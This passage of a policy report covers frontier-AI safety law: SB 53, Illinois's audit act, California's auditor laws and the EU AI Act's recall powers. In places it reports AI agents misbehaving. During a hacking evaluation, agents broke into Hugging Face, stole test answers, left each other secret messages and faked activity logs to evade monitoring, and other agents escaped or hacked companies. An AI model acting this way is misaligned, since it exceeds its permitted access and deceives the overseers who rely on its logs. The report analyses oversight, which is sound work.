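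Some of the remaining provisions are stricter than SB 53. Companies must describe their safety measures "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will receive the reports and oversee compliance. A specialised office should be better at noticing an evasive framework than an emergency agency that also handles earthquakes and fires. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the office will work.

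The amendments also narrowed what companies have to report. Under the original bill, an incident counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. That could include a model that escaped or acted without a user's request, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The Hugging Face attack, the year's best-known case, would probably have qualified. The amended law has a much shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 but covers essentially the same four kinds of incident, which may not include that attack.

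The retreat in New York fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Several companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a requirement to publish one changed little for them, whereas a release ban could have kept a product off the market.

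### SB 53 in its first year

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had issued fuller versions of their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. According to KQED, the index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if a model came near certain red lines. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons. The index's grades measure how good the frameworks are, so a company could score badly while fully complying with the law.

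The first public accusation of a breach came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This coding model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, a level at which its framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

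OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect measures and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the documents ambiguous.

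Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that showed the model fell outside it. A court could overrule that interpretation, but only if the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's explanation was that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

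The exclusion is narrower than that. It applies to a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. An independent investigation published later in August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. Officials could still reasonably argue that stealing the answers to a test did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the question is less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local only that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

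A duty to report would have changed little here. OpenAI disclosed the attack within days of noticing suspicious activity, well within the 15 days the law allows. The report would also have been confidential, since the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The duty would matter more for incidents that companies do not disclose, such as the German wiki case, but SB 53 did not cover that case either, according to Mission Local.

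Wiener told the site that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its release ban would not have helped with an unreleased prototype, but its yearly audits might have, if an auditor had looked at how well OpenAI isolated its tests. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the bill's opponents in Congress, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate such training instead. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Newsom has ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which required one.

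On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to tighten SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This requirement would close the gap that OpenAI's own agents had exposed, but the state would still have no power to stop a training run or a release. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session and did not say whether it would do the monitoring without a law.

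Enforcement has depended mostly on Attorney General Rob Bonta. In February he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), and in the autumn his office said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Private groups cannot enforce SB 53. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over escaped agents in November under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

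### Can a company comply with a weak framework?

It probably can. SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the duty is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

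The law gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a competitor of Heron's developer writes in its framework that senior staff will "consider" test results and apply the safeguards they find appropriate. If each company then releases a dangerous model without outside tests, Heron's developer can be fined for breaking a specific promise, but the competitor has broken none, because its staff did consider the results. A lawyer who read about GPT-5.3-Codex would probably advise a company to keep its framework flexible.

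Several things limit how weak a framework can be. It must address all ten topics, and one with no thresholds might not comply. The company cannot claim safeguards it doesn't have. Outsiders can also compare frameworks and notice when a company drops a promise, which allowed the Future of Life Institute to criticise four companies for loosening their frameworks. Published frameworks may also help a judge in a negligence case by showing what other developers promise to do.

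New York requires detailed frameworks, which should make evasive language harder to defend, but a company can describe a lax procedure in detail. To rule out weak frameworks, a state would have to set some of the content itself, for example by naming tests that every developer must run or setting a maximum level of risk. Officials or judges would then have to decide how safe is safe enough, which was the difficulty with SB 1047.

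Even a strong framework protects the public only if the company follows it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Wiener's vetoed bill would have had outside auditors verify compliance, and Illinois revived the idea in July 2026.

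## Illinois and California turn to outside auditors

Outside auditors can answer three different questions about an AI company. The differences are clear in the case of Heron, the hypothetical model whose developer promised not to release it until two outside laboratories had tested the safeguards.

- A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. The auditor would look for two laboratory reports dated before Heron's release.
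- An adequacy review checks whether the framework is good enough. The reviewer might decide that two laboratories are too few, or that the company should have planned for trained biologists as well as beginners.
- A safety evaluation checks whether the model itself is dangerous. The evaluator would try to get help with a biological weapon out of Heron.

A compliance audit doesn't establish whether a model is safe. A company can pass and still release a dangerous model if its framework commits it to almost nothing. A missing laboratory report can cause a company to fail even when its model is harmless.

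Illinois and California have so far legislated mainly for compliance audits, in which an auditor can measure a company against its own document. Reviewing adequacy requires an outside standard, and evaluating safety also requires a view about how much risk is acceptable. Focusing on compliance lets lawmakers avoid debating that standard and that level of risk.

### What SB 315 requires in Illinois

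Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor.

Like California's SB 53, the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heavier duties, including the audit, only on large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total.

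Lawyers' summaries disagree about the dates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the signing on 7 July, but Springfield Business Journal published a photograph of Pritzker signing the bill on 6 July. More importantly, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reports, but the statute sets that date only for the framework and the audit.

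| Duty | Who has it | Start date in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report by the day of release | All frontier developers | None of its own |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | None of its own |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | 1 January 2028 |
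| Hire an auditor every year | Large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first counts as large, if later |

The three firms agree that the act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the duties without their own date should start then. During 2027 a large developer must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework. This probably won't matter much, because SB 53 already requires the same companies to publish frameworks.

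The disclosure statement is a little like a licence, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing one. But it mainly identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the act doesn't let officials refuse it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### What the Illinois auditor sees and reports

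The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent, including through experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. These restrictions are a reasonable precaution against leaks, but they will make the auditor's work harder to check later.

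The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. Checking their authority goes beyond formal compliance and could matter a good deal. At OpenAI in 2026, for example, on-call staff decided not to stop the tests that led to the breach of Hugging Face.

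Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removes. Even if officials ask to see the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version, so the company initially decides how much of the criticism the state can read.

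The audit also covers only one section of the act, which deals with the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor who discovered that a company had hidden an incident from the state would have to report the concealment only if it also violated the framework or another duty in the audited section.

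A company that skips the audit, breaks its framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to the audit, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. A bad audit isn't itself a violation, but the auditor's report may supply most of the evidence for a lawsuit over breaking the framework.

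Suppose Heron's developer releases the model in February 2028 without the two laboratory tests. The auditor arrives in the autumn and reports the breach in December, and the public reads about it in January 2029, eleven months after the release. By then many customers may be using a newer model. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

So the audit can't stop a hasty release, but it can deter one if the people making the decision care what an auditor will write months later. It also makes it much harder for a company to hide a breach than under SB 53, which has no routine check.

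An auditor might have helped in the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI would still have written the disputed rule, but the auditor would have had to interpret it.

### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about outside auditors, neither of which requires any AI company to have an audit.

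AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only tests whether models are dangerous may therefore not have to register.

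To register, an auditor pays a fee and lists its qualifications, the laws it audits under and the standards it applies. The state doesn't have to test the auditor's competence first, and must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Once an auditor is registered, anyone can report it for misconduct, and the state can remove it from the register or refer it to the attorney general.

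The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the client within the past 12 months.
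- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can sign a report, then ask the client for a job and start within a week. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to write a favorable report.

If licensed accountants and accounting firms follow their profession's own rules, the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and the contents of reports, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints. This makes it easy for large accounting firms to enter the market. They know a lot about independence and controls, but probably much less about how to judge a test for biological-weapons knowledge.

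The report goes to the client. It must describe the limits of the audit, including any gaps in the auditor's access. This is useful because a clean result means little if the company withheld much of the evidence. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher class of auditor, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show that it can assess a model's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions. That expertise is closer to what an adequacy review or a safety evaluation needs. These organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and changes to their funding, and the state can suspend or end their status.

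### The effect of an audit on liability

No California law requires companies to get these audits, so SB 813 originally encouraged them by offering protection from lawsuits. An early version gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified the model. A later version presumed that such a developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law provides only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

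The retreat was wise. The $50 billion company in the liability example had an expected loss of $0.5 billion from a risky release, and that was its only financial reason to be careful. A complete defence would reduce the loss to zero, so the company would buy a safeguard only if its certifier insisted on it. The company could choose among competing certifiers, and it might well avoid one that insisted on expensive safeguards.

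But the final wording also gives companies less reason to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises that an audit can still help reduce liability. A careful company may want that evidence, while a careless one could reasonably worry that a victim would obtain the auditor's list of deficiencies, so voluntary audits are likely to attract the companies that need them least.

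OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two bills, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). They gave up little, since the laws regulate auditors. A Massachusetts Senate bill would require far more of developers, with an independent evaluation of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed that bill too, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

### Newsom speeds up the timetable

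Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered officials to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. It moves the deadline for the verification organisations' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for opening the register from January 2029 to December 2027. It doesn't change the date on which registration becomes compulsory, so registration is likely to be voluntary for the first 13 months.

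The order also asked for advice by 16 November on four possible changes to state law:

- Large developers would have verification organisations embedded on site for periodic audits and evaluations.
- These organisations would verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file.
- Every frontier model would have a "kill switch", and a verification organisation would keep checking that it works.
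- Companies would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

On-site verifiers could fix the worst problem with a yearly audit, which is that it reviews decisions too late to undo them. Verifiers in the building on 4 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal service, could have asked why the company was about to restart the tests. But they would need the right to see alerts about such incidents and someone to call. A verifier who works among a company's staff for a year may also come to think like them.

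### How much confidence an audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious kind of audit. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole company, including internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's result.

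| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and speaks mainly about one system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risk across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
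| 3 | Takes fewer things for granted, across the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access as the level rises. This can include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and interviews with staff. If information is too sensitive to leave the company, a few members of the audit team could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may see, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

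Illinois's audit is hard to place on this scale. It resembles level 2 in giving auditors access to unredacted documents and examining internal controls, but it mainly checks whether the company keeps its own promises. An audit could provide a high level of assurance on that narrow question and still reveal little about whether a model is safe.

Nobody can yet perform a level 4 audit, so every audit today depends to some extent on the company's honesty. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so OpenAI could have unknowingly given an auditor false records.

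Brundage and colleagues describe the auditing market as still small and informal. Most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. Evaluators with deeper access usually negotiate their own contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish. Demand may soon grow quickly, since six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

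The paper has authors from 27 organisations. Some of these, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, test models or would benefit from an audit market. They know the work well but also have an interest in expanding it. The paper itself warns that audits could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

One of its proposals would address Illinois's timing problem. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. If a state also required the company to complete that review before the release, the audit could affect the release decision.

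### New York City's experience with hiring algorithms

New York City already requires audits of some AI systems. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must compare the tool's results for people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

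*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

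Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Illinois should avoid the worst of this. Its thresholds are numerical, and only a handful of well-known companies exceed them, so a missing audit would be obvious. Discretion is more likely to be a problem within the audit itself. Just as a New York employer can decide that its tool isn't covered, a frontier developer can write a framework that applies the demanding safeguards only to models it judges to be especially dangerous. OpenAI relied on a similar judgment in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor can challenge such a judgment only as far as the framework's wording allows.

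### When the client pays the auditor

The audit of company accounts is the most familiar compulsory audit that the client pays for. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in December 2001.

Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. The client still pays for the audit, and problems persist. In the board's 2023 inspections, auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

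AI auditors face similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The pressure may be worse than in accounting, because a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm, while an AI auditor has only a few possible clients.

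Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for five more years, and discovers a serious breach. If it reports the breach, it thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will hire someone else next year, so reporting has an expected cost of 30% × $10 million = $3 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out and it will lose $40 million of other business, an expected cost of only $2 million, so an auditor that cares only about money would keep quiet.

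Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but that rule doesn't change this calculation, because the auditor gets this year's fee either way and is worried about losing next year's contract.

Two other remedies would change the auditor's decision. If inspectors rechecked audits and doubled the chance of exposure to 10%, staying silent would cost the auditor $4 million on average, so it would report the breach. If the state assigned auditors, the developer couldn't drop one for being strict, so reporting the breach would cost the auditor nothing.

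There is good evidence that such changes work, though it comes from pollution audits rather than AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

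A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but it is much harder to recheck an auditor's opinion that a laboratory "substantially complied" with a loosely worded framework, because two honest experts could disagree. The Gujarat reforms would therefore probably work best for AI if the state also set precise requirements. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show that assigning auditors would be enough on its own.

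### Proposals for stronger audits

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. Waiting periods would make audits harder to staff, because the field is small and many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model work for the companies that build them.

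The advice Newsom had requested, a state report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further. According to CalMatters, it recommends that California license verification organisations, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider having officials assign evaluations to them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The verification organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

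Together these changes would fix most of the weaknesses of Illinois's audit. The auditor would answer to the state, the state could read the whole report, and testing would start before a release. But someone would have to write the standards and decide how much risk is acceptable, without settled science to apply.

The report also proposes letting officials order a company to halt a model at once if an audit or incident gives them compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

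None of this is law, and California has no power to order such a shutdown until legislators pass a bill. They can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. The European Union can already restrict or recall a model.

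## The European Union's power to restrict or recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. The power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI systems from recruitment software to chatbots and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office enforces those rules. A company doesn't need the office's permission to release a model, so officials will usually act after the release.

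### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

The Act places its heaviest duties on companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable. This power partly meets Governor Newsom's objection to the size threshold in SB 1047.

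A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold, or after the company learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission should often receive the notice before training ends. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission may reject this.

Article 55 gives these companies four extra duties:

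- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the equipment it runs on, against theft and attack.

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. The Commission left those details to a Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

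### The Code of Practice as a procedure

The Code is voluntary. A company that signs can point to it as evidence that it meets the Act's duties, while one that refuses has to prove compliance some other way. The chapter on safety and security sets out a procedure to follow before each major release:

1. Identify the risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks and work out how each could lead to harm.
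2. Set acceptance levels. The company decides in advance, in measurable terms, how much of each risk it will accept.
3. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. Decide. The company may go ahead only if every risk is within its acceptance level. Otherwise it adds safeguards and goes through the assessment again.
5. Report. The company sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains its tests and justifies its decision.

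Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the discussion of SB 53, decides in advance that the model may at most double a beginner's chance of making a biological weapon. It then gives the same planning task to two groups of beginners, one with Heron and one without. If 1% succeed without Heron and 3% with it, the developer has to add safeguards and test again. If the success rate with Heron then falls to 1.5%, the developer may release the model.

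But the developer chose the limit. If it had chosen to accept a fourfold increase, Heron would have passed the first time. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to relax just before a launch, but doesn't ensure that the limit is sensible.

The Code normally requires independent evaluators to take part in the tests. A company can do without them if it cannot find a qualified one, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. Companies usually have enough information to make that comparison only with their own models, so the exemption will mostly help successors to existing products. That is a little worrying, because a successor can be more capable and still behave worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

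The Model Report is due by the day of release. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if it has an interim report and thinks the company is acting in good faith. Companies publish only summaries, and only when a model may be riskier than comparable ones already on the European market.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Major Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed by January 2026.

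A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send more requests for information to companies that don't sign (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can order

| Article | Power | Main condition |
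|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so | The company's information is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently |

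The Commission's power to evaluate models is unusually strong. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, adds the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were looking at. By comparison, an Illinois auditor may have to read sensitive documents on the company's premises without taking notes.

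Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it also removes it from people who already use it. For a hosted chatbot, a recall would mean switching the model off for European customers. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. Such a settlement could produce safeguards much faster than a contested recall, although vague promises would achieve little even if binding.

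A company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual revenue under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same cap applies to ignoring requests for information, though Christoph gives it as 1%. For Heron's developer, with $3 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $90 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

That is still only about eleven days of revenue. If Heron brought in 80% of the company's income, two weeks of sales would cover the fine. Open defiance seems unlikely, because it would risk further fines and alarm customers. But a company could rationally launch early and accept a fine if it didn't expect a recall.

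The implementing regulation also gives the Commission something close to a power to block a release. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

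This power could in principle stop Heron just before its launch, but it might not survive a challenge in court. The regulation cites as its authority two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. A company could argue that an order to keep a model off the market goes beyond such arrangements.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

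In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which left the powers in Articles 92, 93 and 101 unchanged. The main delays are to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

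The amendments also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which should include ChatGPT, and to systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These powers could matter in a dispute over a release, since staff may know about warnings that were left out of a Model Report.

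### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the companies had failed to publish summaries of their training data, and the office asked them about the missing summaries and about copyright.

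Another set of requests dealt with safety, including security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Some of these requests went to developers of the world's most advanced models. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. It announced the requests on 1 September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

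When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

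The Commission appears to have gone no further by early December, having announced no compulsory evaluation, Article 93 order or fine against a model developer. Four months is early, and a regulator should ask questions before it withdraws a product, but the recall power is still a threat that the Commission has not carried out.

The EU's record on online platforms suggests that a contested case could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it two years later. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a fine that slow would arrive long after the company had replaced the model. Interim measures and negotiated commitments therefore matter more than fines for model releases.

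### Reading the report after the launch

Suppose that Heron's developer sends its Model Report on a Friday morning and releases the model that afternoon. The developer has met its deadline, but people are already using the model when the AI Office starts reading the long technical report. The Commission has good grounds for an interim order if the report shows that the developer exceeded its own acceptance level. But if the developer chose a generous level and stayed within it, officials first have to show that the level doesn't satisfy the Act.

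The office may know about Heron much earlier, from the notification during training, and can ask questions then. But the Act doesn't require the company to wait for the office to finish.

The AI Office also has few people for the job. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is about one compliance official for each company that received the August requests. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

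A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and can alert it to a systemic risk. Employees of AI companies can report violations through a whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These alerts and reports may help a small office decide which company to question.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, because a hundred well-qualified people could examine five or six developers quite closely, but not if they also had to chase dozens of companies for copyright summaries.

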